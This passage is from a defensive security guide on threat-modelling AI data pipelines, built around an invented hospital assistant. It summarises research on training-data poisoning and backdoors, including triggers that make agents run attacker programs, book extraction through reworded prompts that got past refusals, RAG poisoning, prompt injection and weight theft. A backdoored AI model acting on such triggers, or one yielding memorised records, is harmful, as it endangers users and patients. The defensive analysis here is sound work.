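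Maps that omit logs are nearly as common, because logs belong to the people who run the system rather than those who built it. If the access column lists no support staff, the logs are probably missing. An analyst can check by putting a made-up sentence into a dummy patient's letter, asking the assistant for a draft, and searching the hospital's systems for the sentence the next day. The search will find copies in readable text, but not those in embeddings or in compressed or encrypted data.

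Some teams list the derived data but treat it as harmless. A sign of this is that protection drops partway along the pipeline. For example, only four people may open the letters, but the whole engineering department can download the index or the weights. The drop may be justified, but the map should then give a reason other than that the derived data is only numbers.

A map can also leave out the irregularities of the real system. If each location has one owner and every supplier is marked only "trusted", the analyst has probably copied the system's design documents. Real pipelines often include a second index built for a test, an old contractor account that still works, and a supplier whose trustworthiness is unknown. Marking an entry as unknown is more useful in step 2 than leaving it blank, because the analyst can still list ways to attack a location that nobody fully understands.

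## Listing the ways each kind of data can be attacked

In step 2 of the NIST draft, the analyst goes through the map one location at a time and records each attack vector as a source, malicious content and a processor. This form suits attacks that use malicious files better than attacks that only read data. An administrator who copies a saved model sends nothing that looks malicious, so the "content" is an ordinary copy command. Recording the command is still useful because it shows that a filter for suspicious files would not stop the attack.

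### Two public checklists

Nobody remembers every kind of attack, so analysts compare their own list with a public one. NIST's list, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index groups the attacks by goal, which corresponds closely to the security objective from step 1. An analyst who has chosen confidentiality can therefore start with the privacy group, whose nine entries for generative AI include membership inference, data extraction and leaks from user interactions.

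An entry becomes a vector if the analyst can name a source, content and processor for it at a location on the map. Otherwise, the analyst strikes it out and notes why. The invented hospital would strike out "prompt extraction" (getting a model to reveal its developer's standing instructions) because those instructions contain none of the hospital's letters.

Copying the whole index would produce a long but incomplete list. The index covers attacks on machine learning, so it has no entry for stolen passwords. It also lists model extraction under predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) but not under generative AI, although people also copy language models through their outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call their terminology a starting point, not an exhaustive list.

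MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, is organised by the stages of an intrusion, from the attacker's first research to the final theft or damage. It lists techniques for each stage and includes case studies. This makes it good for finding missing segments of an attack path, while NIST's index is better for finding whole attacks that the analyst forgot. An analyst who has written "somebody copies a checkpoint" can use ATLAS to look up how that person might have got into the training cluster, and may find a segment that is easier to block.

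### Training data: poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data may want to make the model worse in general, teach it one falsehood, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That made the largest models look safest, since they train on the most text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), using about twenty tokens (words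 or parts of words) of text per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text.

The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings. All the models trained on 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, whatever their size, but 100 documents were too few.

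The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the larger corpus would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents. A large training set is therefore not a reason to discard a poisoning vector in step 2.

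The 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

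Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and the effect of later training in a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model issued this command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued it.

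Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, for instance as a note about a software fix, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced only 3.2%. This makes it harder to filter out poison by its format, because the more effective documents also look more ordinary.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, using the rare-string trigger. The command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught gibberish in the earlier study. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that 250 documents are enough for one easy behaviour and that a useful attack may need much more poison.

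Work on fine-tuning also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, though the number needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 runs in which researchers tried to implant a backdoor that made a 4-billion-parameter model misuse its tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning just 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make a model comply with harmful requests over 90% of the time when it saw the trigger. A later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers disabled this backdoor.

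An attacker also has to get the poisoned data into the corpus. One way is to buy lapsed web addresses that a dataset still lists, as the stranger did in the earlier medicine example. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would be enough to poison around 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images.

Public comment sections are another route, and a useful example of how to estimate a vector's likelihood by splitting it into segments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl and simulated the rest of the path without posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. When they inserted poisoned comments there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text,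 and 5.5% of those survived filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To place 250 documents, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. The same analysis ruled out web adverts as a route because the crawler does not save their text. Without that check, an analyst might have listed adverts and comments as equally serious threats.

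Graf and colleagues also found that larger models retained less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues instead found that backdoors grew stronger in larger models. The results may differ because Graf's team planted a general preference for one company over another, while Hu's planted a response to a specific trigger. Because the findings conflict and both teams used models far smaller than the current frontier, an analyst shouldn't assume that a larger model is either more or less vulnerable.

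### Memorisation and extraction

Confidentiality attacks on training data usually exploit memorisation, where the weights make a particular training passage a very likely output. Training data extraction recovers such a passage. In this attack, the source can be anyone with access to the model, the content is a request designed to make the model output the passage, and the processor is the model.

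*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for extraction. A researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The test is simple to repeat, but it can understate the risk because it misses passages that the model reproduces with one word changed. It can also overstate the risk because a real attacker may not have the opening.

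The safeguards on commercial models reduce extraction but don't prevent it. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and, if that worked, kept asking for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had tried misspelt and rearranged versions of it, 258 for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

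These are the best results, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against using the figures to rank the models. A famous novel is also an unusually easy target because so many copies and quotations of it are online, whereas a discharge letter may occur in a training set only once. The experiments do show that a model's refusal to repeat a text isn't evidence that the text is absent from its weights.

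Much medical text is standard wording, so a raw count of memorised words would overstate the harm to patients. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) examined clinical notes that a model had memorised, in a test where the attacker knew some details of the patient's visit. Of the memorised tokens in the main sections of the notes, 36% were template text, such as headings and stock phrases. However, doctors also copy passages from one note into the next, which probably makes memorisation worse. Among the memorised passages that revealed something medical about a particular patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes.

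The hospital's letters are likely to have both features. An analyst who tests the assistant should ignore "Thank you for referring this patient" and look for diagnoses, dates and names. Two other studies suggest how to make such a test fair. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) ran the same tests on a model before and after fine-tuning it on patient records, which separates what it memorised from what it could have guessed. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write the section on further treatment in German discharge summaries, and masked the personal details detected in that section so that the model wasn't directly trained to produce them. Leaks can then come from parts of a summary that the model only had to read.

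### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and submits it to see how the model responds. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data. The harm depends on the dataset. Membership in the invented hospital's set shows only that someone was once a patient there, but membership in a set from an HIV clinic would reveal a likely diagnosis.

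Researchers disagree about how well these attacks work on language models, largely because they disagree about how to measure them. One dispute concerns averages. Suppose a test correctly identifies half of the people in a training set and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. If an attacker tries 10,000 names, of which 100 are in the set, the test flags 50 names correctly and 495 wrongly. Only 9% of the flagged names are in the set, even though the test seems accurate. For this reason, many researchers now report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate.

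A second dispute is about the comparison group. Some early studies took their non-members from texts written after the model's training ended. An attack could score well on such a test by recognising newer topics and dates, without detecting memorisation. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) used members and non-members from the same sources and found that most attacks did little better than guessing.

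That result may not hold for a fine-tuned model. Duan's team studied pretraining, in which a model typically trains on each text in an enormous corpus about once. The hospital's set is small, and its engineers may train on it several times, which gives each letter more influence on the weights. An analyst can still reasonably rank membership inference low for the hospital because membership reveals little there, even though the attack may be possible.

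### Retrieval indexes

Poisoning a retrieval index requires no model training. The source is anyone who can add a document to the index. The content is a passage that begins with text resembling a question users are likely to ask, so that its embedding is close to the question's, and then gives a false answer. The attack has two vectors, because the search service selects the passage and the model then reads it and repeats the answer.

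*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* covers PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded over 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. That is far fewer than 250, but each set of five affects only one question, and an engineer who finds the documents can end the attack immediately by deleting them. An attacker can also put an instruction in a document instead of a false answer, which is prompt injection.

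The confidentiality risk specific to an index is that an attacker may turn its embeddings back into text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, embed the guess, compare the two embeddings and correct the guess. After repeated corrections, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover, and the attacker needs access to the embedding model to check guesses.

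Recovering text from embeddings matters most as an attack when the embeddings are sent without their text, for example to an outside company that runs the search service and believes it holds only numbers. The invented hospital's index also stores the passages, so a thief who reached it could read them directly. The analyst can therefore cross embedding recovery off the list and keep ordinary theft.

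### Weights: theft and copying

The fullest public example of step 2 for a single kind of data is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND. It covers only the confidentiality of the most advanced models' weights. The RAND team listed 38 attack vectors and judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Most of the vectors, including stolen credentials, break-ins, bribed employees and equipment tampering, are not specific to AI.

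The team then defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations
- SL5: those organisations' top-priority operations

The levels turned a list of vectors into a scale others could cite. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, uses RAND's levels to state how well the company should protect model weights. A March 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI named SL3 as a minimum. Under the final code, from July 2025, developers are to define which attackers they intend to stop.

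A hospital can follow RAND's order of work more easily than it can reuse RAND's list of attack vectors. The RAND team asked who could realistically carry out each vector before deciding which ones to defend against. The example hospital is unlikely to face a top-priority operation by a foreign state, since its weights are an adapted version of a model that anyone can download. It should expect criminals and curious employees, and it can drop the vectors that only a state could carry out.

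An attacker can also copy a model without access to its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called model extraction or, among developers, distillation. The source is an account holder, the content is a large number of ordinary-looking requests, and the processor is the model that answers them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, the three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

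A single request in such a campaign may look the same as a customer's, and the harm comes from all the requests together. This vector can be as serious as theft of the weights for a company that sells access to its model. It matters little to the hospital, because a copy of the model's skill at writing discharge letters has little value, and the answers would reveal patients' details only if V2, described below, also worked.

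### Attackers who help one another

Step 2 produces a list, which encourages the analyst to judge each attack separately. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 40 papers in which one attack on a machine learning system affected another. In 28 of them, an attacker tampered with the training data and someone exploited the finished model. In the other 12, both attacks were on a finished model. The attackers may be different people with different aims, and one can sell the results to the other.

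Poisoning can help later privacy attacks because unusual records make a model memorise more. An attacker who can add records but can't read the rest of the dataset may therefore make other people's records easier to extract. Because poisoning is an integrity vector, an analyst who discarded all integrity vectors in step 1 would miss this confidentiality risk.

Duddu and colleagues also tested five combinations that nobody had tried before. In one, the attacker wanted to learn whether one group made up 45% or 55% of the celebrity photographs in the training data. The attacker trained imitation models and studied how they differed. This gave the right answer 70% of the time when the imitations were trained independently, and 98 to 99% of the time when they were copied from the target model using its outputs. On a second set of photographs, copying raised accuracy from 55% to more than 90%.

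One attack can strengthen another, but only to a point. In another test, the attacker added reconstructed training images to his own data before attempting membership inference. At a fixed low rate of false alarms, his detection rate on one dataset rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when reconstructions made up half of his data, then fell to 2.1% when they made up three quarters. The researchers suspect the rate fell because errors in the reconstructed images accumulated.

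Some attacks interfere with each other. Poisoning an image classifier made it harder to copy, as the researchers had predicted. With the largest number of queries on the harder dataset, the copy agreed with the original on 67% of test images before poisoning and about 40% after. But poisoning also made the original much less accurate, so it is a poor defence against copying.

These experiments used small image models, and their percentages don't carry over to a hospital's language model. The general point does, and simple arithmetic shows its size. Suppose the analyst gives the extraction of letters a 2% chance in a year if the attacker starts with nothing, and 20% if he already has the openings of some letters from the logs. If there is a 30% chance that somebody leaks the logs, the overall chance of extraction is

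0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

That is more than three times the figure for extraction alone. (All the numbers are invented.) Instead of calculating this for every pair, analysts only need to add a column to the list for what each vector would give another attacker, and raise the estimate for an unlikely vector where a likely one makes it easier.

### Five vectors for the hospital

With confidentiality as its objective, the invented hospital keeps five vectors from a much longer list. The location numbers are those on its map.

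| Vector | Location | Source | Content | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: stolen credentials | 1. Export store | A thief with a data engineer's password | A login and a request to download the letters | The storage service |
| V2: queries that make the model repeat letters | 3. Fine-tuned weights | A person with a doctor's account | Openings of letters, with requests to continue them | The fine-tuned model |
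| V3: a copied checkpoint | 2. Training cluster and checkpoints | An engineer, or someone using an engineer's account | A command to copy the file elsewhere | The cluster's file system |
| V4: letters read in logs | 6. Logs | A member of the support staff | A search for a patient's name | The program that displays the logs |
| V5: a hidden instruction that fetches another patient's letter | 4 and 5. Retrieval index, prompts and outputs | The writer of an outside document that a doctor has pasted into a letter | An instruction to look up another patient | The model, then the search service |

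The hospital keeps V1 because it would expose all 40,000 letters in full and because stolen passwords are common. It leaves the earlier segment, in which the thief gets the password, to its general security plan and should record that decision.

V2 is less likely to succeed and would probably expose fewer letters. It stays on the list because it bypasses a permission the hospital relies on. The search service shows a doctor only the current patient's letters, but the weights contain traces of every patient's, and the model has no separate permission for each trace.

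A checkpoint is less useful to a thief than the letters, since he still has to extract them from it, but V3 removes most of the obstacles. On his own computer he can try millions of requests without appearing in the hospital's logs, and he can read the exact probability the model gives each word. He can also choose an older checkpoint from before the engineers removed some of the letters. The analyst should note that V3 makes V2 easier.

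V4 requires no technical skill. The support worker has a valid account and a reason to open the logs, and looks up a neighbour. One such search exposes a few letters, but the worker could search every week for years before anyone noticed. These searches also supply the openings V2 needs.

V5 depends on a design flaw: the search service doesn't check that the assistant is requesting the right patient's data. The assistant's software might enforce the hospital's rule that doctors see only the current patient's data, while the search service does not. In that case, a hidden instruction could put one patient's diagnosis into another patient's draft. The doctor reading the draft might delete the diagnosis, but by then the draft would also be in the logs.

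The analyst records the discarded vectors with a reason for each:

- Membership inference: it reveals only that someone was a patient.
- Recovery of text from embeddings: the index already holds the text.
- Copying the model through its outputs: the hospital does not sell its model.
- Poisoning by outsiders: mainly an integrity threat, but return to it if outsiders ever gain a way to add letters, because it can make V2 easier.
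- Theft from the record system: outside the map.

The last two entries show why the reasons are worth keeping. A change to the system could make either vector relevant again, and the next analyst would know from the reasons what to look for.

### When integrity is the objective

Suppose the hospital decides to send simple letters without a doctor's review, and therefore puts integrity first. The data and the map stay nearly the same, but most of the attack vectors change.

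| Location | Under confidentiality | Under integrity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export store | V1: a thief downloads letters | Someone adds false letters, or changes the test set so that a bad model passes |
| 2. Training cluster and checkpoints | V3: someone copies a checkpoint | Someone alters a checkpoint from which training will resume |
| 3. Fine-tuned weights | V2: queries bring out letters | Someone replaces the approved weights, or the supplier's model arrives with a backdoor |
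| 4. Retrieval index | V5: the search service fetches another patient's letter | Someone inserts a false passage, such as a wrong allergy |
| 5. Prompts and outputs | V5: the other patient's details appear in a draft | A hidden instruction changes the advice in a draft |
| 6. Logs | V4: support staff read letters | False corrections return to the training set |

V2, V3 and V4 no longer apply because reading a letter doesn't change it. V1 keeps its source and processor, but the attacker now uploads files instead of downloading them, so an account with read-only access to the export store is no longer a threat. V5 still applies in an altered form, since an instruction that can fetch the wrong letter may also be able to change a dose.

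The confidentiality model could leave out the supplier, but the supplier matters now because the web pages on which it trained its model are a source of poison that the hospital cannot inspect. The backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues survived several rounds of clean training, which gives the hospital a reason not to rely on its own fine-tuning to remove one.

Someone with a doctor's account could also submit false corrections, which would pass from the logs back into training. A backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* would require at least 750 false letters, or about 1.9% of the hospital's 40,000. Comparing each department's share of the letters with its usual share might reveal that many. The 90 examples in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* would amount to about 0.2% and could easily go unnoticed. Neither experiment involved medical letters, so the hospital can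 use these numbers to judge what its checks would catch but not to set a safe limit.

Some poison has no trigger and simply makes the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than an otherwise identical clean model. Their results roughly follow

damage ≈ C × εᵃ

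where ε is the poisoned share of the data, C is a constant and a is an exponent that determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share does. If a were 2, cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth, and small amounts would hardly matter. Halder and colleagues proved that a is normally 2 when the model responds smoothly to contamination. In their training runs, though, it was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

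To explain this, they solved a simplified mathematical model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. In this model, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each thing to be learned. With one plausible setting for the rare examples, it is about 0.67 when data is limited and 1.5 when data is ample. Cutting the poison to a tenth divides the damage by about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. The theory concerns pretraining, and a fine-tuned hospital model may behave differently. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss a small share of bad letters when the training set is small. A faulty export script can also produce such letters without an attacker, with the record system as the source and the training program as the processor.

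## Choosing controls and estimating how well they work

The security objective from step 1 shortens the list of controls the analyst has to consider in step 3. The invented hospital puts confidentiality first, so a control that only detects altered files is no use in its model. If the hospital put integrity first, that control would be among the first to consider.

### Official lists of controls

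The most general public list of controls for AI data is *AI Data Security*. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their foreign partners issued version 1.0 in May 2025. Its ten practices range from choosing sources to erasing old drives, and most of the detail concerns integrity. If there are few poisoned examples, the agencies suggest adding clean training data to outnumber them. That advice now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues found five months later that their backdoor needed no more poisoned documents in a large corpus than in a small one.

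*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), matches AI threats to controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It does this separately for four parts of a system (its environment, software platform, model and data) because the same control can need different checks in each. It also discusses residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

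Their most useful rule for a data-centric analyst is that a model can't leak sensitive information later if it runs locally and doesn't change when it processes that information. If it does change, the organisation must treat the model itself as sensitive. The hospital's fine-tuned weights therefore need the same protection as the letters, and an engineer shouldn't copy them to a less secure test machine. The rule also suggests that, before any other control, the hospital should consider not fine-tuning on letters at all. The assistant could still retrieve a patient's earlier letters from the index, though its drafts would probably match the hospital's style less well.

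NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, covers predictive AI and uses equipment maintenance and the screening of job applicants as its cases. The proposed controls include least privilege, provenance, differential privacy, limits on personal data in training, and threat modelling. NIST starts from the attacks in AI 100-2 and assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a system of moderate importance, so an organisation without them can't use the overlay as a complete list.

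The overlay for generative AI, which would suit the hospital better, comes later in the series. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but later moved the target to April to June 2026. In early December 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST had renamed the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series of voluntary overlays in 2027 if it has the resources.

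These lists are good for finding candidate controls but less helpful for choosing between them. NIST's proposed template for each overlay entry has fields for lifecycle stages, assumptions and related attacks, but none for effectiveness or cost.

### Access control and encryption

Under least privilege, each person and program has only the access their work requires. In the hospital, the cleaning program has to read the raw letters, but the program that runs the finished assistant doesn't. Setting this up takes little beyond the time somebody spends working out who needs what, and doing so again when people change jobs.

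Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen access is useful. If a program's key expires after an hour, a thief who finds last month's key in an old script can't use it. But a training run lasting three days has to renew its key many times. If renewal fails at night and ruins a run, an engineer may well create a permanent account for the training program, with a key that doesn't expire.

The best measurements of multifactor authentication come from the companies that run login services. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts and found that multifactor authentication lowered the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts with leaked passwords. Many large-scale attackers try a long list of accounts and move on when they can't get into one, so these figures probably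 overstate the protection against a thief who wants one particular hospital's letters.

Encryption protects data from anyone who gets the file without the key. Modern processors encrypt quickly, and *AI Data Security* recommends encrypting data in storage, in transmission and during processing. In all five of the hospital's vectors, however, a working system decrypts the data for the attacker. Disk encryption would keep someone who stole a drive from the server room from reading it, but drive theft isn't one of the five vectors.

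Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine, so that even the server's administrator can't read it. The hardware can also prove to a remote user which software it is running. The agencies recommend these protected areas, called secure enclaves, for processing sensitive data. Enclaves would be worth the extra hardware and engineering if the hospital trained its model on a cloud company's servers. But they would do nothing about V2, because the protected program would answer the attacker's questions just as it answers a doctor's.

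### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically make a different file with the same value. A plain hash stored beside a dataset gives limited protection, because an intruder who replaces the dataset can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem because creating a valid one requires a secret key. The agencies recommend that the person who revises a dataset sign the new version, and that engineers stop a training run if the database fails its check.

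A hash check would have stopped the stranger with the lapsed web address in the earlier medicine example. If the list's maintainers had stored a hash of every page they checked, the scraper could have discarded any page that no longer matched. But it would also have discarded every page that an honest owner had updated, leaving almost nothing from a site that changes daily.

Hashes can't detect data that was already false when they were computed. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so a vandal can edit a page shortly before it is copied, and the copy will keep the false version. *AI Data Security* cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

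### Filtering, deduplication and removal of identifiers

Filters remove records that look false, malicious or odd. They take computing time and also remove unusual but genuine records, which in a hospital may be the letters about rare diseases.

Deduplication removes repeated text, including near-copies that differ only in formatting or a few words. This helps protect confidentiality because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it occurred ten times in the training data rather than once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reported that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Those models also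 needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so deduplication has unusually few drawbacks. Removing duplicate files isn't enough for the hospital, because doctors copy paragraphs from one letter into the next.

Removing identifiers means finding names, dates, addresses and record numbers and either deleting them or replacing them with invented ones. Invented replacements have the advantage that a real name the software missed looks just like the false names around it. The neural network in *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found 99.25% of the identifiers in one collection of hospital notes and 97.38% in another. If each of the hospital's 40,000 letters contained ten identifiers, those rates would leave between 3,000 and about 10,500 of them in the training set. A letter can also identify someone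 without naming them, for instance by describing a local mayor's fall from a horse.

### Differentially private training

Cleaning removes the details that somebody thought to look for. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

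Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means "the probability that", and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. The number δ (delta) allows for unlikely exceptions, and engineers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records. If both ε and δ are 0, the record makes no difference, so the model can learn nothing from it.

Suppose D contains one patient's letter and D′ doesn't, and let S be all the models that would repeat a certain sentence from that letter. Suppose a model trained without the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sentence by coincidence. The table shows the highest chance that a model trained with the letter could have of producing it under the formula, ignoring δ. The last column shows the result for membership inference, which is how confident an attacker who starts at 50% could become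 that the letter was in the training set.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance that the model repeats the sentence | Highest certainty about membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 in a million | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7 in a million | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in a million, or 0.3% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee against membership inference is practically worthless, but a sentence that is hard to guess remains fairly safe. The guarantee sets no limit on how well an attacker can infer an easily guessed fact. For example, if one patient in twenty has diabetes, multiplying that probability by e^8 (about 2,981) gives an upper bound above 1, which any probability satisfies.

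The standard way to train with differential privacy is to compute a separate gradient for each example instead of one for the whole batch. The software shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients up, and adds enough random noise to hide any single example's contribution. It then divides by the batch size and updates the weights as usual. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the software tracks the total privacy loss, ε, and stops training when it reaches the limit.

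An analyst has to ask what counts as one record. If the hospital's engineers treat each letter as a record and achieve ε = 1, a patient with one letter gets the protection in the table's second row, but a patient with eight letters gets only about ε = 8, the last row. The people who come to hospital most often, who tend to be the sickest, would have the weakest protection. The engineers can avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record, but they need to add more noise.

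The noise lowers accuracy. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2022) measured the drop in accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The language model RoBERTa-Large scored 87.8% with ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without differential privacy. On turning structured facts into sentences, a task closer to letter writing, the best private model scored 43.8 on a measure of overlap with human-written text, against 48.1 without privacy. Larger models did better than smaller ones. These models are old and small by current standards, so the hospital would have to measure the drop on its own letters.

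Differential privacy reduces accuracy much more when a model is trained from scratch than when it is fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, the model has already learned general language from public text, so the noise affects only what it learns from the private records. *VaultGemma* (Google, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. Its abilities were comparable to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google detected no memorisation when it gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages.

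A formal privacy guarantee may not cover the data that needs protecting. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with differential privacy for each sentence still leaked about 3% of the personal details, probably because a name that appears in many sentences can influence the model a little through each one. It therefore makes sense to combine differential privacy with the removal of identifiers and duplicates.

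### Log redaction and deletion

The software that removes identifiers from training data can also redact logs before they are written to disk. It will miss a similar share of identifiers, and it has to work on every request without slowing the assistant down. Deleting old logs is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on recognising identifiers. If the hospital keeps logs for thirty days, a curious employee can search only one month's requests instead of several years' worth.

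Deleted logs often survive in backups. One remedy is to encrypt each month's logs with a separate key and then destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. The agencies list this method, called cryptographic erasure, for drives that an organisation is about to reuse or throw away. The main drawback of both measures is that engineers lose material for investigating errors. The hospital could still record who used the assistant and when, and keep that record for longer, without the text.

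### When attackers adapt

Souppaya and Scarfone suggest estimating a control's effectiveness as the percentage of attacks it would stop. This works fairly well for accidents and for thieves who don't know about the control, but it is misleading when an attacker can try again or change methods.

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, for example, filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned comments that reached them, but an attacker with automated software needs only to post about 18 times as many. Repetition has a similar effect on a filter that stops 95% of malicious requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is

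1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%

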